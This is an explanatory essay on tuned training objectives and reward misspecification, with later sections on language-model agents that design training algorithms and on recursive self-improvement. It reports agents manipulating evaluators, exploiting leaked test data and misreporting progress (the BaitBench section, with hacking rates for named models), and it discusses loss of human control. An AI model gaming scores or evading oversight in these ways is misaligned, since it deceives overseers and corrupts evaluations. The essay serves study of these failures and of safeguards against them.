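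These results are good evidence that the best training reward for a limited learner can be very different from the designer's. They don't show that such a reward misleads a stronger learner, because the researchers tuned the reward separately for each planning depth.

Two tuned rewards transferred well when tested in new surroundings. One grid had a dark room whose two squares looked the same to the agent, and the other had a fan that blew the agent away from the worm. In each case the agent's model of the world was wrong in one place, and the tuned reward penalised going there. In the windy grid, the designer's reward led to 0.0335 worms per step, the reward tuned in that grid to 0.0806, and the reward tuned in the dark-room grid to 0.0782. But both grids used the same agent, with the same weakness, so it still needed the correction.

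Changing the learner is riskier, because a reward can overfit to a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in computational experiments in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. People also act as an outer loop when they adjust a reward until their agent trains well, and the researchers found similar overfitting when they watched experts design rewards this way.

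*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that an agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and its true reward drops sharply once its capability passes certain thresholds. The flawed rewards it tested led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. These results show that a more capable learner can exploit a difference between the reward it is trained on and the true one. Because people wrote the flawed rewards by hand, the results don't show how often an outer loop creates a harmful difference.

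### When a reward for a means becomes a trap

In the grid experiment, drinking was a means to eating. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) showed in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a slight reward for a means can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

Their example has three states: a common state with a true reward of 0, a means with −1 and an end with a large number $M$. In the common state, an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. At the means, it can stay or go on to the end, and from the end it returns to the common state.

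If $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a round trip lasts 102 steps on average and earns a true reward of 99, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. If the training reward for the means is 1 instead of −1, round trips earn $101/102 = 0.99$ per step in training, while staying at the means earns 1. An agent that maximises the training reward will therefore stay at the means forever, and its true reward will be −1 per step, the worst possible. If the training reward for the means were 0.9, round trips would still earn more than staying, so the agent would still get the best possible true reward.

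Marklund and colleagues define the general mistake as training on a mixture, $(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$, where $r$ is the true reward and $V$ is the value of a state, including the later rewards it leads to. They prove that however small $\beta$ is, the best policy for the mixture earns −1 per step if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever a very rewarding end is hard to revisit and an unrewarding means is easy to revisit.

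Neither this paper nor the work on optimal rewards connects the two results, but a small extension of the example does. Suppose a short-sighted agent considers only the expected reward at the next step. With the true reward, it never leaves the common state, because the only place it can go gives a reward of -1. A training reward of 1 for the means leads it to move there. It then goes on, because going on gives 100 and staying gives 1.

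| Agent | Training reward for the means | Behaviour | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −1 (the true reward) | Stays in the common state | 0 |
| Short-sighted | 1 | Makes round trips | 0.97 |
| Far-sighted | −1 (the true reward) | Makes round trips | 0.97 |
| Far-sighted | 1 | Stays at the means | −1 |

The same change to the reward gives the short-sighted agent the best possible result and the far-sighted agent the worst. An outer loop that tuned this number on the short-sighted agent could not identify a safe value, because every value between 0 and 100 produces the same behaviour in that agent and so the same outer score. Any value above about 0.99 traps the far-sighted agent. The example uses numbers that make the trap as bad as it can be, so it shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

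Learning a reward from people's choices can cause the same mistake. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Standard methods treat the choice as a sign that vegetables give more immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves and judge them partly by where they lead, these methods recover $V$ instead of $r$, apart from a constant.

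### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy can never make true performance worse. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards rank in opposite ways:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards.

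One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, nine times out of ten, then earns 0.9 on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns less on the proxy (0) but more on the true reward (1).

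Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. If the possible policies include all small random variations of some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two rewards have weights that point in different directions, some small change to the policy will increase one return and reduce the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy. If the list of possible policies is finite, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward.

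The theorem applies to an outer loop that tunes a reward, provided that the number of states and actions is finite and rewards don't depend on the earlier history. Unless the tuned reward ranks policies exactly as the outer objective does, the two disagree on some pair of policies, though training won't necessarily find that pair. The definition also counts harmless disagreements, such as those over a policy that does enormous good but scores badly on the proxy, because an agent is unlikely to discover such a policy.

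In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy leaves out at least one. They prove that fully optimising any such fixed proxy can push true utility below any chosen level. This requires that large enough changes to the world are always either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

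Their example is a site that ranks content by advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores content diversity and community well-being. Optimising this proxy increases total utility at first and later reduces it. An outer loop with a short horizon could measure only the increase.

### One level above training and one level below

Hubinger and colleagues describe optimisers on three levels. The base optimiser is the training algorithm, such as gradient descent. A meta-optimiser, one level above, produces or tunes the base optimiser. A mesa-optimiser, one level below, is a trained model that runs its own search. Developers build a meta-optimiser to optimise, whereas a mesa-optimiser can appear in training for any task if search works well for that task.

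Hubinger and colleagues wrote their 2019 paper about mesa-optimisers and explicitly set meta-optimisers aside, so their arguments don't apply directly to tuned losses. But they note that meta-learning can itself work by producing a mesa-optimiser. In two systems they discuss, gradient descent trained a recurrent network on many different reinforcement learning tasks. The trained network could then handle a new task without retraining, which its developers took as evidence that it was running its own learning procedure. Hubinger and colleagues thought at the time that this kind of research had come closest to producing mesa-optimisers. The objective of a learning procedure that forms inside a model is harder to examine than a tuned loss, because nobody writes it down as a formula or network.

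If an AI service that designs other services runs a search of its own, it is both a meta-optimiser relative to the services it designs and a mesa-optimiser relative to whatever trained it.

Objectives drift for similar reasons on both levels. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may give a mesa-optimiser proxies to pursue because these save computation. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would avoid stubbing a toe only after working out that the injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Avoiding pain takes much less computation, just as using the bonus for new actions took less than planning eight steps ahead.

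Hubinger and colleagues describe misaligned models that behave well only because of their limitations. In one hypothetical example, a cleaning robot aims to minimise the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It would do its job until it learned that the belief was false. They call their analysis speculative.

A model trained on a hand-written objective can fail to pursue what its designers intend in two ways. The objective may not capture their intention (the outer alignment problem), or the model may not pursue the objective (the inner alignment problem). *Reward Function Design* describes a common form of the inner problem, in which an agent judges its plans by a learned value function that approximates the reward in familiar situations but diverges from it in new ones.

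Tuning an objective leaves three possible gaps between what the designers want and what the model pursues. The outer objective may not capture the designers' intention, the inner objective may differ from the outer one, and the model may not pursue the inner objective. Outer alignment, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, covers the first two gaps, so it can fail in two places instead of one.

A third gap doesn't have to increase the total distance, because gaps can cancel. In the worm experiments, the tuned reward moved away from the designer's reward but brought the agent's behaviour closer to what the designer wanted. The comparison also makes hand-written objectives look better than they are, because they often have the extra gap too, where it is harder to notice. For example, designers who want a low error rate but train on cross-entropy have already chosen an inner objective that differs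 from their measure of success.

### When the objections hold

A learned objective may change only how quickly a model reaches the optimum, without moving the optimum itself. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this is true of a reward bonus with the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, $s$ is the current state and $s'$ the next. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent gains $\Phi$ when it enters a state and gives it back on leaving, so it can't profit by staying or going round in circles.

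A bonus of this form removes the trap in the three-state example. If $\Phi$ is 2 at the means and 0 elsewhere, arriving at the means earns $-1 + 2 = 1$, so the short-sighted agent still goes there. Each further step spent there earns −1, while going on to the end earns 98. A round trip earns 99, the same as with the true reward, so the far-sighted agent makes round trips too.

Outer loops don't produce objectives with this property unless their designers build it in, as the developers of Learnt Policy Optimisation did with the conditions on its drift function. Curiosity bonuses usually lack it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives the standard example of the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent rewarded for novelty can get stuck in front of a screen of random noise. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell have since developed broader criteria for limiting such effects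 by treating what the agent knows as part of its state. The loss with $\varphi = 4$ meets no such condition, because it moves the optimum.

Tuning can also repair a bad objective. In the dark-room grid, the designer's reward led to 0.0138 worms per step and the tuned one to 0.0895, close to the best possible result of 0.0903. The case for tuning is strongest when the outer loop scores the learner that people will use, over the full length of training and in realistic conditions, because the inner objective is then unlikely to have effects that the outer loop hasn't measured.

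The theory of incomplete proxies partly supports this reply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that frequent updates to the proxy can guarantee steady improvement if the optimiser wastes no resources, it changes the world slowly compared with the rate of updates, and each new proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most. An outer loop that keeps adjusting the objective during training, as FRODO does, is closer to this arrangement than one that freezes the objective and passes it on to other users.

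An outer loop can correct the inner objective only towards the outer one, so someone has to know which attributes the outer objective should measure. For example, OpenAI's release evaluations in April 2025 didn't measure sycophancy, so tuning against them would not have removed it.

Some problems with an objective are easy to see when it is written as a short formula. Anyone who knows that the right answer is 2 can see that a loss with its minimum at 4 is wrong, and the best reward in the hunger and thirst experiment is only four numbers. A network such as Disco103 has no short formula that people can check in this way.

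But reading a formula doesn't always reveal its consequences. In the three-state example, training rewards of 0.5 and 1 for the means look equally harmless, but whether they trap a far-sighted agent depends on how long a round trip takes. Booth and colleagues found that experts typically set rewards according to how good they judge each action to be in each state. This can specify the wrong task, because a reinforcement learner maximises the total reward over time.

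Designers can test for drift more directly by using the tuned objective to train a stronger learner than the one in the outer loop, for longer, and then checking the outer score. One such run would expose both $\varphi = 4$ and the trap. The test can't cover learners stronger than those the designers have.

### Recovering an objective in words

When a training objective is a large network, researchers can try to describe it from its effects. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduced Obj-Disco, which describes the reward used to train a language model as a weighted list of objectives in plain English.

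Obj-Disco uses copies of the model saved at different points in training. It looks for prompts where its current list of descriptions explains the reward badly, and shows another language model how the answers to those prompts changed during training. That model proposes descriptions of the change, such as "increase response length and verbosity". Obj-Disco picks the description that most improves the fit to the reward. It keeps that description if a panel of language models can use it to score answers consistently and the scores follow a predictable trend over training. The process repeats until the list is long enough.

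To check the result, Chen and colleagues trained new models on the recovered objectives. These models consistently earned over 90% as much of the original reward as models trained on it directly, so the lists capture most of what the reward encourages during training. This doesn't show that the lists and the reward agree elsewhere, since the outer loop also chose $\varphi = 4$ for its good score after training. The lists could also omit an objective with a small weight without lowering the figure much.

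Even a small weight on an unwanted objective can matter. In a case study, the researchers used a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. One recovered list gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear advice, 0.27 to longer answers and 0.08 to being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in 20 of 34 trials. Asking a language model once for a list found none. Choosing from 15 objectives that people had written in advance did so in 15 trials, and chance could easily explain the difference between 15 and 20. Unlike a list written in advance, Obj-Disco doesn't require anyone to guess the problem beforehand.

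People also struggled to recognise the objectives from examples. Chen and colleagues showed participants answers chosen to illustrate one objective and asked them to pick that objective from four options. Participants were right 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% when the examples were chosen at random and the 25% expected from guessing.

So far, the method has recovered rewards for language-model behaviour that people can describe in words. Many tuned objectives don't reward behaviour of this kind. For example, a loss that flattens out for large errors, or a rule that sets targets for predictions with no assigned meaning, may have no plain-English description that a panel of language models could score.

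## Language-model agents that tune the training of other models

Language models can now write training objectives as code and test them. An objective written as code is easier to check than one stored in a large network. The outer optimiser in these systems is an agent, meaning a language model that runs programs, reads the results and decides what to do next over many steps. The simplest such system is Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a loop that keeps an edit to a training script only if the validation loss falls.

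An agent can read error messages and training curves, guess why a run failed, and draw on what it has learned from published research, whereas a meta-gradient gives only a direction in which to move $\varphi$. Unlike a meta-gradient, an agent may also be able to edit the program that computes its score.

### One cycle of POISE

In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used agents to improve the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains language models to reason. Their system, POISE, uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro to search for better ways to train a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters. The small model's training is the inner loop, and $\varphi$ is the algorithm's code. The outer objective is "Overall", a weighted average of scores on six sets of maths problems.

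The search starts from GRPO, a standard algorithm. The model answers each question eight times, and a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If one answer is right (reward 1) and seven are wrong (reward 0), the right answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

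One cycle of POISE has five steps:

1. POISE picks a parent from an archive of earlier algorithms. The archive holds each algorithm's code, training curves, scores and a written diagnosis.
2. Gemini reads the parent's record alongside some contrasting algorithms and research papers. It proposes several changes and selects one.
3. Gemini writes the code, checks that it matches the proposal and corrects faults within a limited number of attempts.
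4. POISE trains the small model on 5,000 maths problems, with the same learning rate and batch size for every candidate, and tests it on the six sets.
5. Gemini writes a diagnosis of what helped or hurt, and POISE adds the results to the archive.

The winning algorithm came from diagnosing a problem in its parent algorithm, AV-GRPO. Badly formatted answers lowered the group's average reward, so well-formatted wrong answers could score above it. For example, if four answers are badly formatted (reward −1), three are well formatted but wrong (0) and one is right (1), the mean is −0.375. The three well-formatted wrong answers therefore get positive advantages, and training encourages them. The new algorithm computes the mean over the four well-formatted answers only. That mean is 0.25, so those three wrong answers get negative advantages.

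POISE evaluated 64 algorithms, including GRPO. The best one scored 52.5 overall, compared with 47.8 for GRPO, a gain of 4.6 points before rounding. The largest improvement was on 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, where the number solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 8 (26.7%) to 13 (43.3%). Those five additional problems account for 3.3 of the 4.6 points.

The search also used Overall to choose among algorithms, so the winner's 52.5 is a validation score and probably overstates its performance. If all 63 variants were as good as GRPO, and chance variation gave each score a standard deviation of 2 points (three AIME problems), the best variant would beat GRPO by about 4.7 points on average. The actual variation may be smaller. Testing the winner on problems not used in the search would show how much of the gain is real.

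The diagnoses need checking too. The search's diagnosis was that part of the improvement came from "analytic-variance scaling", which divides by $\sqrt{\overline{r^2} - \mu^2}$, where $\overline{r^2}$ is the mean of the squared rewards. This equals $\sigma$, so AV-GRPO gives the same advantages as GRPO for the same rewards, apart from the effect of a minimum value for the divisor. AV-GRPO differed from an ancestor that scaled rewards across a whole batch of questions. It also had a stricter penalty for bad formatting and a lower weight on keeping answers varied. Its lead over GRPO must come from the penalty, the weight, the minimum or luck. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that several changes were made at once and describe the explanations as hypotheses.

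That ancestor scored 44.2, less than GRPO, but still led to the winner. A loop that kept only improvements, as autoresearch does, would have discarded it. POISE usually carried three parents forward at once, and in 11 of 21 rounds the best descendant did not come from the highest-scoring parent.

People can also steer the search with plain instructions. When the researchers asked for algorithms that shorten the model's answers without losing accuracy, six of ten new variants shortened them. The best cut the average length by 29% and scored 51.7. Rewording an instruction can therefore be enough to change the outer objective, and a poorly worded instruction can set the wrong one.

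### RLDiscover

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar loop to simulated robots, driving and simple games. A language model rewrites up to five parts of a reinforcement learning program, such as the value target or the loss for value predictions. At first it changes one part at a time, with more attempts on parts where changes have helped. Later it can change any combination of parts.

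The researchers estimate that fully training 230 candidates would take about 1,330 GPU-hours per search. RLDiscover cuts this to about 87 by testing in stages. Every candidate trains once for 50,000 steps, the more promising ones train twice for 200,000 steps, and five finalists train three times for a million steps. The table shows the winners' gains over each search's starting code.

| Algorithm | Starting code | Tasks improved | Median gain |
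|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | The researchers' own | 17 of 17 | 39.8% |
| PPO | The researchers' own | 5 of 5 | 83.6% |
| DQN | The researchers' own | 4 of 4 | 32.1% |
| SAC | Stronger public versions | 9 of 9 | 2.6% |

The last row suggests that much of the improvement in the first row came from repairing weak starting code. On one running task, the search raised the return of the researchers' SAC implementation from 5,094 to 9,054, but a public implementation scored 11,002 before any search.

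Some of the largest gains are the least certain. In one robot task the average return rose 141-fold, but the winning program's three runs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so the whole gain came from one run. RLDiscover also picked each winning program using the same three runs it reports, which favours lucky programs.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the short first test creates a horizon problem, because it can reject programs that start slowly but finish well. But training every candidate at full length limits how many can be tested. On four SAC tasks with equal compute, the staged search averaged 0.784 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.728 for a search with only the short test and 0.700 for a search with only full-length training. The full-length search scored lowest because it had enough compute for just 13 candidates. The single-test searches also lacked the part-by-part stage, so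 the test length doesn't explain the whole difference. The results for PPO and DQN were inconsistent.

The winning programs are readable, and many use the same ideas. In 16 of the 17 SAC tasks, the best program used a loss that limits the influence of large errors, much like the flattened losses that evolutionary search found for predicting numbers. Such losses were already standard, so the language model may have recalled rather than invented them.

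The researchers tested four winning programs on tasks that were not used in the search that produced them. Three beat the baseline on six or seven of eight tasks. The fourth beat it on only two, probably because, judging by its code, it changes its behaviour after fixed numbers of training steps. One of the three successful programs times its changes by the fraction of training completed instead.

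### Searching designs or adjusting numbers

An agent could use this freedom only to adjust learning rates. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, examined 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos, which two agents running Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out over 27 days. The agents chose a pre-trained network to process the frames, a second network to combine the frames over time, a loss function and the training settings.

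Li found that the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores, and hyperparameters within an architecture only 6%. On a second collision dataset, architecture explained 75%. These results show that the agents tried different architectures and that the choice mattered, but not that they chose well, because a random search over good and bad architectures would also produce a high percentage. One network, trained on video, did far better than the alternatives trained on still images, and that alone could account for much of the 94%.

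The comparison with random search is more informative. After 50 experiments, the agents' best average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for ranking collisions above other clips) was 0.985, against 0.965 for random search. After 100 experiments, the agents' best was still 0.985, and random search had reached 0.975. The top random configurations used the same video network. With six networks to choose from, 50 random trials would include it about eight times.

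Even this comparison favours the agents. Li began counting after the last of several software bugs was fixed, when the agents had already seen the results of more than 7,000 runs. Fixing the bugs also caused most of the improvement over the full 27 days. The validation set had only about 150 videos, few enough for a search of this size to fit chance patterns. Li was also testing his own tool. He gives the best score as 0.9245 in one table and above 0.98 in another, so the absolute figures are of little use.

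The agents searched among designs, but there is only modest evidence that they search much better than chance. An ordinary automatic sweep did much of the numerical tuning, expanding each cycle's three to five proposals into about 25 configurations.

### When the searcher can change its own score

Random search can exploit a lucky validation score, but it can't reach outside the settings it tunes. An agent with access to files and a command line has more ways to raise the number:

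- It can alter the test, for example by changing the program that computes the score.
- It can misuse the data, for example by letting test answers influence training.
- It can submit a model that it did not produce by the permitted method.

In these three cases the score may no longer measure the training method at all, whereas a search that only fits noise picks the wrong candidate by chance. With an archive like POISE's, later cycles would then use the false result as evidence.

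*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier evidence of reward hacking by agents. In a benchmark by Atinafu and Cohen, agents manipulated the evaluator in about half of the episodes. PostTrainBench, by Rank and colleagues, asks agents to improve a base model's performance on a benchmark, and *BAITBENCH* cites it as evidence that reward hacking is a problem when models do AI research.

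Their own benchmark, published in August 2026, tests whether agents exploit shortcuts in the data. Agents get a training set, a public test set and a scoring program that they can't edit, and they try to improve the public score. A hidden test set without the shortcut shows whether the improvement is real.

In two of the three tasks, the agent predicts a number. It can legitimately learn to predict part of that number from the inputs, but overlap between the training and public test data lets it look up the rest. The third task has random binary labels, so an honest agent should report that there is nothing to learn. Seven agents each attempted 180 runs, half of them with an explicit rule against leakage and similar shortcuts. Two language models judged whether each final solution was a hack.

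| Agent | Hacking rate, no rule | Hacking rate, with rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The first column is open to dispute, because an agent told only to raise a score might reasonably use every pattern in the training data, and looking up a returning customer's history is normal in many real applications. The second column is better evidence, because the agents had been warned. The rule made a large difference only for GPT-5.4. Kimi's rate is low partly because it did little work, recording no experiments in more than half of its runs.

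In runs that both judges called hacks, six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method at least 88% of the time, so ignorance does not explain most of the hacking. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not reduce hacking (56.3% with the request, 55.6% without).

Hacking was common in the two tasks with overlapping data (82.5% and 72.5%) and much rarer in the coin-flip task (16.3%). The rate also fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because more data makes the honest solution easier to find. The rates therefore depend heavily on how much the researchers' task design favoured hacking. Newer models have replaced these agents and may hack at quite different rates.

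### Which safeguards catch which failures

Read-only scoring files stop an agent from rewriting the test, but they did not prevent the shortcuts in BaitBench, where the scoring program worked correctly throughout. Hidden data can expose both kinds of cheating, as well as ordinary overfitting, unless it contains the same leak. In BaitBench's number-prediction tasks, the hidden error typically exceeded the public error by 1.005 for runs judged to be hacks and by 0.012 for the rest. But the judges saw the hidden scores, so the difference between the two groups partly reflects how they decided.

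DiscoGen, the generator of algorithm-discovery tasks, combines both methods. Even together, they can't show whether an agent trained its submitted model in the permitted way, because a model copied from elsewhere may also do well on hidden data. Someone has to check how the agent produced the model. The table shows what each safeguard can do in principle.

| Failure | Read-only scoring files | Hidden test data | Audit of code and logs |
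|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting noise in the score | No effect | Reveals it | Seldom reveals it |
| Altering the test | Prevents it | Reveals it if scored separately | Can reveal it |
| Exploiting leaked data | No effect | Reveals it if the leak is absent | Can reveal it |
| Submitting a forbidden model | No effect | May miss it | Can reveal it if the logs are complete |

The RLDiscover researchers used the last kind of safeguard, reading every winning program to look for reward hacking and for changes outside the permitted parts. This is possible with 26 short programs but would be slow with thousands. Models cannot yet reliably replace the human auditor. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning Autoresearch* that research agents could not locate hacks well enough on HackBench, a test from Meta's FAIR laboratory.

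In AutoBenchmark, a system by the same researchers, an agent writes the test itself. It creates tasks for other AI agents and revises them over ten rounds to make them hard for these solvers. The agent could easily succeed by making the tasks impossible, so it must supply a reference solution that scores at least 0.9, and a language model checks that the tasks are correct, feasible and useful. Other solvers also attempt the tasks, but the agent never sees their results, so it can't tailor the tasks to defeat them.

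These checks found, for example, that one draft benchmark had answers in its supporting files and that another cited a book chapter when the saved file was only a university's home page. But the same model wrote and reviewed the tasks, so its reviews may miss the faults it missed when writing.

### Models that shape the next models

None of the searches above uses the model it improves to train the next one. In POISE, Gemini improves the training of a small maths model, but that model never takes over the search. An improved model could also help to train its own successor. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965, and people now call it recursive self-improvement.

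The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reserves that term for automation with no human intervention. According to AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, agents at AI companies already write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

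The AutoBenchmark experiments give some idea of how much that human direction helps. When the agent designed a test alone, the test was so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0. With a one-sentence instruction from a person, the agent produced a test about replies to peer reviewers on which Opus scored 83.1. With detailed instructions and selected sources, the score fell to 65.9. On a second topic, the detailed instructions helped less, lowering the score from 90.7 to 84.4. The comparison is rough because the result without human help comes from a single run on a topic the agent chose. The researchers expect it to change as models improve.

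Automation already seems to have sped up research at Anthropic. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help, with substantial uncertainty. On those figures, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress without that help. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and withheld some of the most useful evidence from publication. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, adds that the company was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in showing an acceleration.

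AISI points out that the larger the AI systems' share of the work, the more each generation shapes the next. An inner objective can drift from its designers' intention whenever an outer loop selects it by results. A chain of generations raises the further question of whether the drift builds up. Treat it, very crudely, as one number $d_n$ for generation $n$:

$$d_{n+1} = c\,d_n + e$$

Here $e$ is the new drift that each generation adds, and $c$ is the share of earlier drift that carries over. Suppose $e = 1$ and drift starts at zero. If developers correct half of the earlier drift each time ($c = 0.5$), the total never exceeds 2. If they correct none ($c = 1$), the total reaches 10 after ten generations. If a model with drifted goals also chooses worse objectives for its successor ($c = 1.2$), the total reaches about 26 in the same time.

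A model that cheats on tests of its successor, or overlooks another model's cheating, would raise $c$, while human review and independent tests would lower it. None of the experiments above measures $c$, because each keeps the searching model fixed. BaitBench shows that agents may misreport progress when a shortcut is available, but it does not show that the models they train inherit this behaviour.

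There is no accepted theory to fill the gap either. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. He also uses game theory to analyse how one party should decide whether to start recursive self-improvement when a rival faces the same choice. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise concluded that the evidence was too weak to forecast automated AI research, and that extreme scenarios are hard to detect or rule out in advance.

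Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems. AISI is concerned partly because progress could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards.

### Why it might go more slowly

An improvement loop speeds up only if each gain leads to another at least as large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) models this with elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the size of each gain relative to the one before. In a simplified case with a product of 0.5, a 10% gain leads to further gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on, for a total of about 20% including the first. With a product of 1.1, each gain is larger than the last. Wu's rough calculation from existing data suggests that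 the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

Wu's model also separates narrow ability at AI research benchmarks from broad ability at economically valuable work. Systems could improve at the benchmarks without improving at the broader work, which would be task overfitting on the scale of a whole company. Salvaggio makes a related point about recent gains in maths and coding, where a program can check the answers. He describes a 2026 study in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did poorly at the research, and they did not start again when an approach had clearly failed.

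Computing power and data may also run short. POISE had to train a model for every idea it tested, and at the scale of a leading language model each test would take far more computing power. But Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds a good chance that limited computing power would not prevent a rapid acceleration. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* raises a similar concern about data. Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) argues that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a sudden take-off. Others expect faster progress. Salvaggio quotes a November 2026 prediction by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months.

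Slower progress would not by itself reduce the drift in each generation, but it would give developers more time to find it. Some of the work that slows developers down, such as checking code, also limits drift. Der Spiegel (2026) reported in the summer that AI wrote more than 80% of the code for Anthropic's AI systems, and that developers still had to check it line by line because too much of it did not work. If models become reliable enough for developers to skip these checks, research will speed up, but people will stop reading the code that trains the next model.
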